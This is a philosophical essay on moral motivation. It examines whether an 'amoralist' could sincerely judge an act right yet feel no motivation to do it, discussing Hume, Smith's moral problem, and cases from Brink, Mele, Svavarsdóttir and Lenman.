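# Correct Judgment Without Motivation: The Amoralist and the Epistemic Spock

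## Judgment, motivation and the problem Hume raised

Moral motivation is the branch of moral psychology that deals with how judging an act right relates to being motivated to do it. In most people the two go together. Someone who becomes convinced that she ought to keep a promise ordinarily feels some motivation to keep it, and if she later decides that helping a stranger matters more, her motivation usually changes too. Philosophers disagree about why. Some hold that motivation is part of the judgment itself, so that nobody could sincerely judge an act right and be wholly indifferent to doing it. Others hold that the two are separate, and that a person could make the judgment without being motivated at all.

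Faraci and McPherson (2016), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, take up an example from Michael Smith, whose book *The Moral Problem* (1994) set the terms of much of the current debate. In a version of it, two friends are at home while a charity collects door to door for famine relief. They argue over whether to give, and one persuades the other that she should. When the collector knocks, anyone who had heard the argument would expect her to give. If she did not, they would look for some special explanation, such as a change of mind or a failure of will. Now suppose there is no such explanation. She has the money and no other plans for it. She still thinks she ought to give and would say so if asked, but she stays in her chair because that thought has no effect on her at all.

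Philosophers call a person like this an amoralist, and they dispute whether there could be one. If there could, then even if an agent answered every moral question correctly, we could not infer how it would behave. A parallel question is whether an agent could judge correctly what it ought to believe, given its evidence, and have no inclination to believe it.

### Judging, wanting and being moved

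A moral judgment is the state of mind of someone who sincerely thinks an act right, wrong or required. Faraci and McPherson distinguish a person's attitude from its content. Someone who wonders whether she ought to be a vegetarian, and then judges that she ought to be, has changed her attitude to the same content. Nobody expects wondering to motivate anyone, so the puzzle is about judging, and especially about a person's judgments about herself, of the form "I ought to do this". The definition leaves open whether judging is a kind of believing, because that is one of the points in dispute.

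Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit", an idea that goes back to a story by Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the basket does not match the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it does not match the detective's record, the record is wrong. A belief is like the record because it is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is like the list because the person who has it tries to make the world fit it.

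Smith tried to turn the metaphor into a definition. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire that it be so tends to survive that perception and disposes her to bring it about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, found counterexamples to both halves. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. A fair-weather football fan really wants her team to win, but loses the desire once they start losing. Requiring that the driver trust her perception would repair the first case, but to trust a perception is to believe what it shows, so the definition of belief would then rely on belief. The objection to the definition seems right, but the rough contrast survives it, because it is still easy to say which of the driver's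 or the fan's states is the belief and which the desire. An argument that needs the contrast to be exact is less secure.

Desire in this sense also includes more than craving. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume described "calm desires", such as benevolence or kindness to children, which produce little emotion and are known mainly by their effects. He thought people regularly mistake these for the work of reason. So a person who reports no feeling may still have the desire.

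Motivation is a disposition to act, and a stronger desire can override it. A weak-willed woman in the same position wants to give but wants a good dinner more, so she keeps the money and is ashamed of herself. The collector gets nothing from her either, but she would give if the dinner weren't available, whereas the indifferent woman still wouldn't. Internalism, the view that moral judgment is by its own nature necessarily connected to motivation, can accommodate the weak-willed woman because in its simple form it requires only some motivation, however weak. Internalists do have to rule out or explain the indifferent woman, who has none.

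The literature does not always distinguish between these two women. Star, in *Smith, Michael*, a companion entry on Smith's work, uses "akrasia", the Greek term for weakness of will, for judging an act right and having no motivation to do it. Depression complicates the distinction further. In a passage that Smith often discusses, Michael Stocker observed that a person in despair or exhaustion may see all the good there is to be done and lack any will to do it. In such cases, the motive seems to have disappeared rather than been outweighed.

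### Hume's argument

The argument behind the dispute comes from Hume's *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume was writing against rationalists, who held that moral truths are the same for every rational being and that reason discovers them by comparing ideas. In outline he argued:

1. Moral judgments influence people's feelings and actions.
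2. Reason alone never influences feelings or actions.
3. Therefore moral judgments are not conclusions of reason alone.

Hume supports premise 1 from common experience. People often do things because they think them a duty and avoid doing other things because they think them unjust. If morality had no such influence, there would be no point in working so hard to teach it.

Hume bases premise 2 on his earlier section about the will, where he divides reasoning into two kinds. Mathematical reasoning traces relations between ideas and affects conduct only when someone has a use for the result. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debts. Causal reasoning shows what leads to what, which cannot concern a person who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. Hume also argues, more abstractly, that a passion (his word for any desire or emotion)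 is not a copy of anything and so cannot be true or false. Since reason concerns only truth and falsehood, it can bear on a passion only through a mistaken belief that accompanies it.

Pigden, in *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*, thinks the trouble is in premise 1. Printing "smoking kills" on cigarette packets does influence people, and would be pointless if it didn't. Yet the belief that smoking kills is an ordinary factual belief, and it influences only people who would rather not die. Moral beliefs might work in the same way, through a desire to do right that parents instil along with the beliefs. Hume's conclusion requires moral judgments to motivate without any such desire, and the appeal to common experience does not show that they do. This is a serious gap, and externalists base their position on it. They hold that any link between moral judgment and motivation depends on something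 further, such as a desire to do right.

Pigden also shows that premise 2 has to be stronger than it looks. Suppose a belief could not cause an action directly but could, by itself, cause a desire that then caused the action. Reason would still cause the action indirectly, so it would hardly be impotent. Hume must therefore deny that beliefs alone can produce either actions or new desires.

Philosophers disagree about what Hume meant to prove. Many in the twentieth century took him to have shown that moral judgments are not beliefs. Pigden denies that Hume held this. Hume compares virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which he regards as perceptions in the mind, and nobody concludes that he thought judgments of colour were neither true nor false. Inferring "not a belief" from "not a conclusion of reason" requires the further premise that all beliefs come from reason. Hume also says only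 that people are "often" governed by their duties. Olson (2021), in *Hume's sentimentalism*, likewise rejects the reading on which moral judgments are not beliefs, and finds textual support only for a "modally weak" internalism, on which the link between moral judgment and motivation falls short of strict necessity.

Hume's remark in the *Treatise* that "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it" even seems to allow for the woman in the chair, though the context limits how far it supports that reading. Hume is telling the rationalists that, even if they could show that eternal moral relations exist, they would still have to prove that perceiving them must move every rational mind, which he thinks they cannot do. He does not himself believe in the kind of knowledge he is describing.

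### Smith's three claims

Hume wrote "often", but the modern debate concerns a claim of necessity. In *The Refined Moral Problem*, Smith (2023) restates the three propositions he organised his book around. Each is plausible, but together they look inconsistent.

- **Cognitivism.** Moral judgments are beliefs, in this case about an objective matter of fact.
- **Internalism.** Someone who judges it right to do something is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
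- **The Humean theory of motivation.** Motivation requires a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, and beliefs and desires are, in Hume's phrase, "distinct existences".

Smith had explained the conflict earlier, in his part of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). If a moral judgment is a belief, and the judgment necessarily brings motivation, and motivation consists partly of desire, then a certain belief is necessarily connected to a certain desire. But what a person believes about the world is distinct from what she wants to do about it, and distinct things should not be necessarily connected. It seems that we must reject one of the three claims.

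Expressivists give up cognitivism. They hold that moral sentences express desire-like states, and those who follow A. J. Ayer, the best-known early expressivist, hold that moral judgments are such states and not beliefs. (Older writing calls this position non-cognitivism.) On this view, a moral judgment motivates because it is itself a motivating state, so the woman in the chair has not made one if she really feels nothing. But moral sentences behave in many ways like statements of fact. People negate them, put them into "if" clauses and give evidence for them, and expressivists such as R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn have had to explain how sentences that do not express beliefs can be used in these ways.

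Externalists, among them Philippa Foot in the 1970s and Peter Railton, reject internalism. They say that moral education leaves most people with moral beliefs and, contingently, a desire to act on them. The woman in the chair has the beliefs but not the desire. Externalists can take her at her word, but they have to explain why people like her are so rare.

Anti-Humeans, of whom John McDowell is the usual example, keep cognitivism and internalism but deny that a belief always needs an independent desire in order to motivate. In their view, a person is motivated by seeing her situation the way a morally good person would, so the indifferent woman must have missed something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), anti-Humeans of every kind trace a failure of motivation to a failure of cognition.

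Smith keeps all three claims. He takes moral judgments to be beliefs about what everyone would want if fully rational, and argues that a person who holds such a belief without the matching desire is irrational. The connection between judgment and motivation is therefore a rational requirement that people can fail to meet, so his internalism is one of the weaker, conditional kinds. David Brink objected that a weakened internalism was never inconsistent with the other two claims. Smith disagreed, but Brink's point matters for the amoralist whoever was right about the triad, because how much internalism rules out depends on the phrase "other things being equal".

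### Can a belief motivate by itself?

Much of the argument here depends on the Humean theory, which philosophers state in stronger and weaker forms. Sinhababu defends a version with two parts. The first is that action requires a desire, and needs no mental states beyond a desire and a belief about means. The second is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire was among its premises. This second part rules out the way Pigden's grandparent belief would have produced an action.

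One argument for the Humean theory is that people with the same moral belief behave differently. Two people may both think famine relief is a duty, yet one writes a cheque and the other feels no inclination to. Anti-Humeans reply that the two may differ in some further belief, or that the second person has an inclination that other motives overwhelm. A more ambitious argument appeals to direction of fit. If a belief must fit the facts and a desire need not, no single state could be both, and the hybrids that philosophers call "besires" would be incoherent. Margaret Little answered that a state could have both directions of fit if they concerned different propositions. A virtuous person's state might fit the world by representing that suffering ought to be relieved, and also aim to change the world so that suffering is relieved.

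Anti-Humeans support their view by appealing to experience. Someone who resisted a strong temptation will say she did so because it was right, without mentioning any desire. Russ Shafer-Landau adds the case of a student who enrols in law school because she wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer. Her belief seems to have motivated her, since the desire did not exist. A Humean can say that some other desire motivated her, perhaps a wish to please her parents. Neither piece of evidence is strong, because people are unreliable about their own motives and Hume's calm desires are easy to miss.

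The part of the theory that matters for the amoralist is its claim that beliefs and desires are distinct existences. On this view, a belief may regularly cause a desire, even in everyone who has ever lived, but it cannot guarantee one. So if moral judgments are nothing more than beliefs, someone could make one without having any motive to act on it. Anyone who accepts both claims and still thinks the amoralist is impossible has to find a fault in her other than the missing desire.

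### Judgments and reasons

Internalism about moral judgment is easy to confuse with internalism about reasons, which the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams defended. The first sets a condition on what counts as making a moral judgment. Internalism about reasons is the view that a person has a reason to do something only if she could be motivated to do it. For Williams, that depends on her "motivational set", meaning her existing desires and similar attitudes.

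The two have separate implications for the woman in the chair. If nothing she cares about could ever lead her to give, Williams's view implies that she has no reason to give, whatever she may think. It doesn't settle whether she sincerely thinks that she ought to. She might judge that giving is right without judging that she has any reason to give, because she has never considered how rightness and reasons are related or because she believes that an act can be right even if she has no reason to do it. A philosopher could therefore accept Williams's thesis and still hold that amoralists are possible.

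### Three senses of "could"

When philosophers ask whether there could be an amoralist they may have any of three things in mind, and different evidence bears on each.

A case is conceptually possible if someone who fully understands the words can describe it without contradiction. A married bachelor fails this test, and internalists have usually claimed that the amoralist does too. The evidence comes from thought experiments and what competent speakers are willing to say about them.

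Metaphysical possibility depends on what things are. Nothing without hydrogen could be water, even though the idea of water without hydrogen is not contradictory and people used the word for centuries without knowing any chemistry. Moral judgment might likewise have a hidden nature. Faraci and McPherson describe an argument for this by Jesse Prinz, who points out that moral thinking goes with heightened emotion, that inducing emotions can alter moral judgments, and that people with emotional deficits show matching deficits in moral judgment. He infers that moral judgments consist of emotional attitudes. If he is right, a moral judgment without emotion is impossible, however easily people imagine one. Correlations alone would not establish his conclusion, since emotion might instead be a regular cause or effect of moral judgment.

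Psychological possibility concerns what a human mind, working as human minds do, could be like. Here the evidence is clinical and experimental.

These senses of possibility are nested. One well-documented human amoralist would show that amoralists are possible in all of them, because whatever happens is possible in every sense. Failing to find one would be evidence only against their psychological possibility.

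Mixing the senses can also spoil an argument. *The motivation argument and motivational internalism* (Eggers, 2015) examines a modern argument descended from Hume's, which concludes from internalism and the Humean theory that moral judgments are not just beliefs. Philosophers usually mean internalism as a truth about the concept of moral judgment, but the Humean claim that beliefs never motivate alone often reads like an observation about human psychology. Read that way, the premises support at most the conclusion that human moral judgments are not in fact mere beliefs. There could still be beliefs that motivate by themselves, and some of those could be moral judgments. The argument shows what moral judgment must be only if the Humean claim is also a necessary truth. Similarly, a proof that no human being could be like the woman in the chair would not show that no other kind of mind could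 be.

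## The amoralist: the cases and the argument built on them

An amoralist is someone who makes sincere moral judgments about what she herself ought to do and is not at all motivated to act on them. An example of such a judgment, from the online philosophy index PhilPapers, is "It is morally obligatory for me to do F". A woman who thinks her neighbour ought to visit his mother, and has no inclination to do anything about it, is not an amoralist, because her judgment is about what he ought to do.

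The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "amoralist" more narrowly, for someone who is apparently rational and strong-willed as well as indifferent. A severely depressed person who has lost all motivation would fit the wide definition but not the narrow one. Two philosophers could therefore disagree about whether amoralists are possible merely because they use the word differently. To avoid this, it helps to use "amoralist" for the wide class and "clear-headed amoralist" for its rational, strong-willed members.

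### People who resemble the amoralist

The amoralist differs from the hypocrite, who professes moral views that he does not hold, or does not live by, and wants others to think better of him than he deserves. The amoralist holds the view she states, and she may be open about her indifference to it.

The amoralist is clearly different in theory from the weak-willed person, whose moral motive loses to a stronger desire, but the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, lists everyday examples that externalists might cite, including a bully who taunts an overweight classmate while accepting that he shouldn't, and two co-workers who eagerly begin an affair they both believe is wrong. Neither is clearly a case of amoralism. The bully may feel a slight reluctance that his enjoyment outweighs, and his behaviour would look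 the same if he felt none.

A moral sceptic doubts that moral judgments are ever true, or that anyone knows which ones are. If he is consistent, he does not make the moral judgments that the amoralist makes, though he may still be kind to people. Another kind of sceptic accepts that some acts are right and doubts only that this gives anyone a reason to do them. He could be an amoralist, and his is one of the more troublesome cases.

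The amoralist in Bernard Williams's *Morality* (1972) is a man on whom moral considerations have no hold, and who asks why he should do anything they recommend. Williams imagined someone like the gangster in a film, who cares about his mother or his child but gives no weight to general considerations about other people. Williams asked whether such a man could come to accept morality. He thought that anyone who sometimes helps another person because she needs it already has the kind of thought that morality requires, and could come to accept it by extending his sympathies. Internalists can accept that there are many such gangsters, because a man who rejects moral considerations need not make any moral judgments that fail to motivate him.

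### The cases

David Brink put the amoralist at the centre of the modern debate in a 1986 paper and a 1989 book. Ferreira (2025), in *O debate sobre motivação no realismo moral naturalista não reducionista*, describes Brink's amoralist as someone who has full command of moral vocabulary and grasps what morality requires, but is unmoved by it. Brink gives almost no biographical detail about him and uses him to support externalism. If sympathy is as deep and widespread as Hume believed, nearly everyone will have some desire to do what they take to be their duty, so moral motivation will be common and predictable without being necessary. Brink can therefore admit that amoralists are rare, because his argument requires only that they be possible.

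Brink's amoralist has no biography, so it is hard to say why anyone should believe that he means what he says. Michael Stocker had already described a more convincing person in *Desiring the Bad* (1979), a politician who once worked to relieve suffering all over the world but has become disillusioned and now has no interest in helping anyone except his family and close friends. His career is evidence that he understood and meant his moral judgments, and he has not since concluded that the suffering of strangers doesn't matter. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, discuss a similar person, who still says that a life of service is good but no longer cares about anybody but herself. They observe that it seems natural to credit her with the judgment, and much less natural to credit someone who says the same thing but has never cared about other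 people. The politician's history therefore makes him more believable, but it also limits what the case shows, because a lifelong amoralist would have no such history.

In Alfred Mele's 1996 case, depression causes the lack of motivation. Overton (1997) quotes his description of a woman who became clinically depressed after her husband and children died in a plane crash. For years she had looked after her ailing uncle, believing that she was morally required to. Perhaps she still believes it, but she now has no motivation to help him. Mele called this condition listlessness and used it against philosophers who think that a moral belief is itself a motivating state. Depression could presumably remove the motivation from any moral belief while leaving the belief intact, and a belief that can survive that loss is not itself a motivating state. So if genuine moral beliefs had to be motivating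 states, nobody would ever have had one, which Mele expected even committed internalists to find absurd.

Overton accepts that the listless woman keeps her moral beliefs, but thinks she has lost the ability to form intuitive moral judgments about new situations. She can still remember what she used to think and deduce consequences from a principle. Overton's evidence is that people would not ask someone in her state for help with a moral problem. This seems plausible about severe depression, and it suggests that her beliefs may be something like a record of judgments she made when she was well. This picture is compatible with Mele (1997), since it does not include any beliefs that are themselves motivating states.

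*Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation* (2011) raises a different doubt by arguing that listlessness is a credible counterexample only if actual depression, rather than an invented illness, produces it. This is a surprising condition for a thought experiment about what is conceivable, but it is reasonable if the woman seems believable only because readers think they know what depression does to people.

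Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999) describes a character who is not ill. Virginia asks Patrick to help a politically persecuted stranger, which he could do without much sacrifice. He agrees that he is morally obliged to help, but does nothing because he can't be bothered with such things. The case's main contribution is the way Svavarsdóttir tells it. She reports only what an observer would see and hear, so that internalists and externalists can agree on the facts before they argue about what is going on in Patrick's mind.

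James Dreier's sadists (1990) go beyond indifference. They know which things their society calls morally good, and those things repel them. If they themselves judge these things good, moral judgment can occur together with a motive to do the opposite. As Dreier describes them, however, they may only be keeping track of other people's opinions. Richard Joyce's character Eugenie, whom Bromwich discusses, avoids this problem because she grew up with an especially sensitive moral sense before a group of libertines corrupted her. She still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but now charity repels her and wickedness attracts her. According to Bromwich, many philosophers find a purely evil agent like this harder to believe in than an indifferent one. A person can easily lose interest in morality for a time, but a basic desire to do evil because it is evil is much further from ordinary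 psychology.

### Cause and scope

These people differ in why they lack motivation and in how much of it they lack.

| Case | Cause | Judgments that do not move the person | What still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The politician | Despair | Those about helping strangers | Family and friends |
| The bereaved woman | Illness | Her duty to her uncle, and perhaps every duty | Perhaps very little |
| Patrick | Indifference | His duty to the stranger, and apparently his other duties | His ordinary concerns |
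| Brink's amoralist | Indifference | All moral judgments | Whatever else he wants |
| The sadists | Malice | All moral judgments | Their other desires, and an aversion to the good |

Simple internalism is a claim about every moral judgment, so even one judgment without motivation would refute it. But when a person is indifferent to only one of her duties, we may suspect that she never quite accepted that duty. The woman who sits in her chair while the charity collector knocks is open to this suspicion, since an argument persuaded her only a few minutes earlier.

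A person with no motivation of any kind raises a different difficulty. If the bereaved woman no longer eats when she is hungry or answers the telephone, we learn little about moral judgment in particular from her failure to help her uncle, because nothing else moves her either. The most informative amoralist lies between these extremes and, like Brink's, is indifferent to all his moral judgments but still pursues everything else he wants.

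### From conceivable to possible

Externalists use these cases in an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. One can coherently conceive of a person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something and has no motivation to do it.
2. Whatever one can coherently conceive of is possible.
3. So such a person is possible.
4. If simple internalism is true, such a person is impossible.
5. So simple internalism is false.

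The argument is valid, and step 4 only states what simple internalism means. Whether step 2 is true depends on the kind of possibility involved. It is false for metaphysical possibility, as the example of water without hydrogen shows, so the argument cannot refute Prinz's view that moral judgments consist of emotional attitudes. For conceptual possibility, which internalists usually mean, step 2 is close to true by definition.

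But the argument then depends entirely on step 1, and a person can think she has conceived of something when she hasn't. Most people can picture a village barber who shaves all and only the men in the village who do not shave themselves, until someone asks who shaves the barber. Patrick's conversation with Virginia is easy to picture too, but one pictures only a man saying certain words and then doing nothing. Bromwich therefore holds that a counterexample must be both plausible and incompatible with internalism. An internalist can agree that Patrick would talk this way but deny that he has made a moral judgment.

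People also react differently to these cases. *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* describes how internalists use similar thought experiments to support their view. They imagine someone who uses moral language without being motivated, and expect us to be reluctant to say that she has made a moral judgment. In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that the crucial cases often produce conflicting intuitions, and that theoretical bias may be partly responsible. Björklund and colleagues also mention the more radical explanation that philosophers have different concepts of moral judgment. If so, step 1 could be true of what one philosopher means by "moral judgment" and false of what another means.

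Smith (1997) raised a related complaint about a longer thought experiment by Mele. Mele imagined a planet where most adults have a general desire to do whatever is morally required, and where nobody acts morally without it. A woman there falls into a deep depression and loses the desire. Lie-detector tests, brain scans and behavioural tests all suggest that she still believes she is required to do something but has no desire to do it. Smith objected that someone who thinks moral beliefs motivate by themselves will already reject the description of the planet, because on that view people with moral beliefs do not need a general desire to be moral.

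This is a fair criticism, since the set-up does assume that moral beliefs need help from a desire, but Mele has a good answer. He says that, for all anyone knows, human beings are like the people on his planet, and our moral beliefs move us only with the help of desires we already have. If psychologists discovered that this was true, anyone who insists that such creatures are impossible would have to say that no human being had ever been a moral agent. Mele suggests that philosophers ask themselves whether they would say this. I suspect most of them would give up the theory first, which is some evidence that their concept of moral judgment leaves open whether moral beliefs need a desire's help.

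Svavarsdóttir's argument does not depend on step 1. An internalist and an externalist can both explain Patrick's behaviour. The internalist may say that Patrick has a motive too weak to show, while the externalist says that he has none. But the internalist also has to rule out the externalist's explanation as incoherent. In ordinary empirical inquiry, anyone who wants to exclude a hypothesis that is not obviously defective has to justify excluding it. The internalist could try to do this by arguing that the best account of moral concepts implies internalism. But it would then be circular to use internalism to test which account is best, as philosophers have often done.

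Robert Johnson objected that Virginia's own behaviour favours internalism. He expected her to keep telling Patrick about the injustice in detail, as if trying to convince him of something he had already accepted, which would suggest that she can't really believe he has accepted it. Svavarsdóttir (2001) doubted that people usually do this, and guessed that many just give up. Even if Virginia did persist, she might be hoping that the details would stir some feeling in Patrick. She might also be assuming that anyone who bothers to make moral judgments cares about morality a little. That assumption is reasonable and compatible with externalism.

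Wallace (2001) found the burden-of-proof argument persuasive, whereas Bromwich thinks externalists have declared victory too early. The argument establishes less than the argument from conceivability would. It shows that internalists can't dismiss Patrick just because their theory has no room for him, but it doesn't prove that he lacks all motivation, or that anyone could.

### Why the clear-headed amoralist is harder to explain

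If a case like the depressed woman's is possible, simple internalism is false. An internalist can still retreat to Smith's weaker claim, which covers people only insofar as they are rational. Depression plausibly interferes with a person's rational control over what she does, so the internalist can agree that the woman believes she ought to help her uncle and explain her lack of motivation by her illness.

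This explanation does not apply to someone who is cheerful, sleeps well and pursues her other aims with energy. Smith saw that a critic could adapt Mele's thought experiment to attack the weaker claim. He imagined another woman on the planet who believes that she is morally required to do something, has no desire to do it, and is not irrational in any way. The psychologists test her too, and their results support her account of herself. Smith could not see why someone who accepted Mele's description of the depressed woman should reject this one. He therefore advised internalists who held the weaker view, as he did, to look for a mistake in Mele's argument, even though it was directly aimed at a stronger view.

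The two women's cases differ slightly, though. A lie detector might give some evidence of what a person believes, but it is hard to see how a brain scan could show that she is rational despite her indifference, when the dispute is over whether that indifference is itself irrational. Mele made a similar point in reply. If someone had a good independent argument that rational people must be moved by their moral beliefs, then no test could reveal an exception. Internalists need such an argument because, although they could point to a disorder that everyone recognises in the depressed woman, the only thing wrong with the cheerful woman is the indifference they are trying to explain.

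Wallace's discussion of Patrick suggests how the amoralist might escape the charge of irrationality. In one version, Patrick agrees that his obligation to the stranger counts strongly in favour of helping but still doesn't care, perhaps because he is depressed. Wallace calls this Patrick irrational because his motives don't match his own view of his reasons. In another version, which Wallace thinks is the more natural reading, Patrick agrees that he is morally obliged to help but denies that this gives him any reason to do it. Wallace compares him to someone in mid-career who doesn't accept that there is any reason to save for retirement. That person may be imprudent, but he isn't irrational, because he isn't failing to follow any judgment of his own about what he has reason to do. Wallace believes a clear-headed amoralist of this kind is wrong about her reasons, but her motives don't conflict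 with her own view of them.

Making her highly intelligent rules out more explanations of her indifference. She can apply moral concepts to new situations, notice inconsistencies in other people's moral arguments, and change her view when she learns new facts, so it is hard to say that she is confused, has forgotten something, or has failed to see what follows from her principles. Overton's point about the listless woman doesn't apply to her either, because her friends might well bring her their moral problems and find her answers useful. The case is most awkward for anti-Humeans, who have to say what she has failed to understand. If their only evidence that she has missed something is that she is not moved, they have not explained her indifference.

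But the woman's intelligence doesn't by itself show that she makes genuine moral judgments. An externalist can't stipulate that it includes a complete understanding of morality, because internalists deny that anyone could have that understanding and remain indifferent. Expressivists have even less reason to worry, since someone can be extremely intelligent without having the desire-like state they think moral judgment involves.

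## Whether the amoralist really makes moral judgments

Internalists can reject the amoralist without accusing her of lying. They can accept that she calmly says "that would be wrong" about the same acts other people call wrong, and that she has no inclination to avoid them. But they hold that she uses moral words without making moral judgments, so her indifference is not a counterexample to their claim that moral judgments motivate.

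### What other people call "wrong"

The best-known version of this reply comes from R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952). Hare noticed that people sometimes use a moral word to report opinions they do not share, which they can signal in print with inverted commas. Faraci and McPherson give the example of someone who dislikes the local customs and writes that "justice" around here involves many public beatings. She means that the local people call the beatings just, though she disagrees, and she can say this without wanting anyone to be beaten. If the amoralist always uses "wrong" to mean "what people call wrong", she too is only describing other people's opinions.

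The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this use with an unrepentant criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence and tells the judge, in a remorseful tone, that what he did was "wrong". The example is slightly misleading, because the criminal wants the judge to take the word in its ordinary sense and is therefore insincere. Hare's amoralist can be sincere, and what she says may well be true. Patrick agrees that he ought to help a persecuted stranger but can't be bothered. In the fuller description that Bromwich quotes, he is honest to the point of cruelty and has nothing to gain by misleading Virginia, so it is hard to call him a liar. An internalist can still say that he is speaking in inverted commas, because that doesn't require him to be insincere.

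Brink objected that this reply does not take the amoralist seriously enough. In a passage quoted in *amoralist challenge to internalism* (2005), he says we can imagine someone who regards certain demands as moral, and not just as conventionally moral, and yet remains unmoved. Such a person could disagree with everyone's moral opinions. Suppose she says that eating meat is wrong in a society where she knows nobody else thinks so. She can't mean that people call it wrong. Joyce's Eugenie, whom wickedness attracts, is similarly independent. She trusts her own moral judgment so much that if she thought some pleasure wrong and the whole world thought it permissible, she would still want it for being wrong.

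Lenman (1999) replied in *The Externalist and the Amoralist* that an outsider can disagree with the people whose opinions she is reporting. An atheist may believe that he interprets Scripture better than believers do, and he may be right. Similarly, an amoralist may think she applies a society's moral code better than the people who accept it. If the meat-eaters all agree that needless cruelty is wrong, she can say that eating meat is wrong by their own standards, even if none of them has noticed. But the reply doesn't work when she rejects the standards themselves, just as the atheist can't claim, as an interpreter, that Scripture itself is mistaken.

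Lenman accepts that his reply works only for small disagreements, but he doesn't think large ones help the externalist. If an amoralist had moral opinions wildly unlike anyone else's and didn't care about them, we would start to wonder what she was talking about. We would more readily accept that a man with equally strange opinions was making moral judgments if he lived by them. Lenman thinks externalists should expect the reverse, because the man's opinions would also distort his desires and behaviour, making him even harder to understand. But an externalist can explain why we would accept his judgments as moral ones. If he says it is wrong to step on shadows and goes to great trouble to avoid them, his behaviour is evidence of what he thinks, whereas we have only the amoralist's words to go on. That makes her opinions harder to identify, but it doesn't follow that she has none.

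Hare's diagnosis fits some people better than others. When Stocker's disillusioned politician says that relieving suffering is good, he seems to be reporting his own opinion rather than anyone else's. Patrick discusses moral questions intelligently and at length, and seems to have his own views on controversial policies, but says he gave up trying to live by moral standards long ago. According to Wallace, Svavarsdóttir thought the inverted-commas reading was an unnatural way to understand such a cynic. She held that internalists should adopt it only if they could show, on independent grounds, that nobody can acknowledge a moral requirement without being motivated by it. Hare's reply does not supply those grounds, since it only describes what the amoralist might be doing if internalism were true.

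### The colour analogy

In Michael Smith's version of the reply, amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail", and they need not be talking about other people's opinions. Smith supported this view with a comparison to colour, which Galvão (2022) sets out in *Motivação Moral*.

A woman blind from birth might still apply colour words reliably, perhaps by using an instrument that measures the light from a surface and reads out a name. Some philosophers say that she lacks the concept of green, because having it consists partly in being able to have certain visual experiences in suitable conditions. Others say that she has it. It would be a mistake to try to settle this by pointing out that she always uses the words correctly, because both sides already accept that and disagree about whether correct use is enough. Smith thinks Brink makes the same mistake when he describes someone who uses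 "right" and "wrong" reliably and takes this to show that the person has moral concepts. Internalists think that having those concepts also requires being motivated in suitable conditions.

The phrase "suitable conditions" allows Smith to treat depressed people differently from other amoralists. A sighted person in a dark cellar can't see any colours, but she hasn't lost her colour concepts. Smith can likewise say that a depressed woman still makes moral judgments, because depression is not a suitable condition for being motivated by them. He can still deny that a cheerful amoralist makes any.

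Externalists can reply that the analogy takes for granted what Smith has to show. Seeing is plausibly part of understanding "green" because green is a way things look, and the blind woman has never seen anything look that way. Motivation is part of understanding "wrong" only if the two words are alike in this respect. An externalist may think "wrong" is more like "poisonous". People learn that word because they want to avoid what it describes, but someone who didn't mind dying could understand it perfectly well.

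The reply succeeds if Smith is trying to prove that the amoralist lacks moral concepts. But he can also use the analogy to make a weaker claim, that her reliable use of moral words does not prove that she has those concepts. For that, he needs only one kind of word that people may be able to use reliably without having the concept.

Even if we accept the analogy, it doesn't rule out every amoralist. A woman who goes blind at forty remembers what green looks like, and when she asks for her green coat, nobody thinks she is trying and failing to make a judgment about colour. If moral concepts are like colour concepts, the politician who once cared about strangers should still have them. The analogy might therefore exclude a lifelong amoralist, but simple internalism covers every moral judgment, so it has to exclude the politician too.

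### A planet of amoralists

Lenman defends the view that anyone who makes a moral judgment has at least some desire in favour of what it requires. He uses "desire" broadly, and notes that a moral judgment can motivate in many ways. Someone who thinks swearing is wrong may swear less, try to break the habit, tell others to stop, bring up her children not to swear, or vote for a party that opposes swearing. A complete amoralist would do none of these things. Lenman therefore asks readers who find a case convincing to check whether the person is indifferent in every way. Patrick's opinions about public policy, for instance, might affect how he votes. This check is sensible and probably rules out many everyday examples, although it can't show that every possible case would fail it.

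Lenman's main challenge to externalists is to say what the amoralist's belief amounts to. If someone believes that an act is good but doesn't care about it at all, how does she differ from someone who doesn't have the belief? He imagines a planet called Amorality, whose inhabitants are much better than we are at discovering moral facts. Moral scientists in their universities record these facts, much as astronomers here record facts about distant stars. People find the results interesting, but they never change what anyone wants or does. Lenman finds the story preposterous, but thinks it shouldn't be if externalism is true.

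Lenman adds that the inhabitants couldn't all be using "good" in inverted commas. If everyone meant "what other people call good", the word would mean what others say that others call good, and so on forever. Somebody has to use it in another way. He assumes that this other use must involve motivation, but the regress doesn't show that. An externalist can say that it expresses a belief about what is good, which an indifferent person could share.

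The strangeness of the planet is harder to explain. An externalist might follow Brink and say that concern for morality is so deeply rooted in human nature that a whole planet without it is bound to seem bizarre. Lenman answers that a single amoralist would then seem bizarre too, but the externalist needs her to be believable.

Externalists have a better explanation. Moral concepts may exist only because most people care about morality, and still be available to someone who doesn't. Prices are similar. There would be no prices on a planet where nobody had ever wanted to buy or sell anything, but a hermit who wants nothing can know exactly what a loaf of bread costs in the nearest town, because he learned about prices from people who buy things. This explanation concedes that moral judgment requires motivation somewhere in a community, which is all that some recent internalists claim. It doesn't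 support the claim that each person who makes a moral judgment must be motivated.

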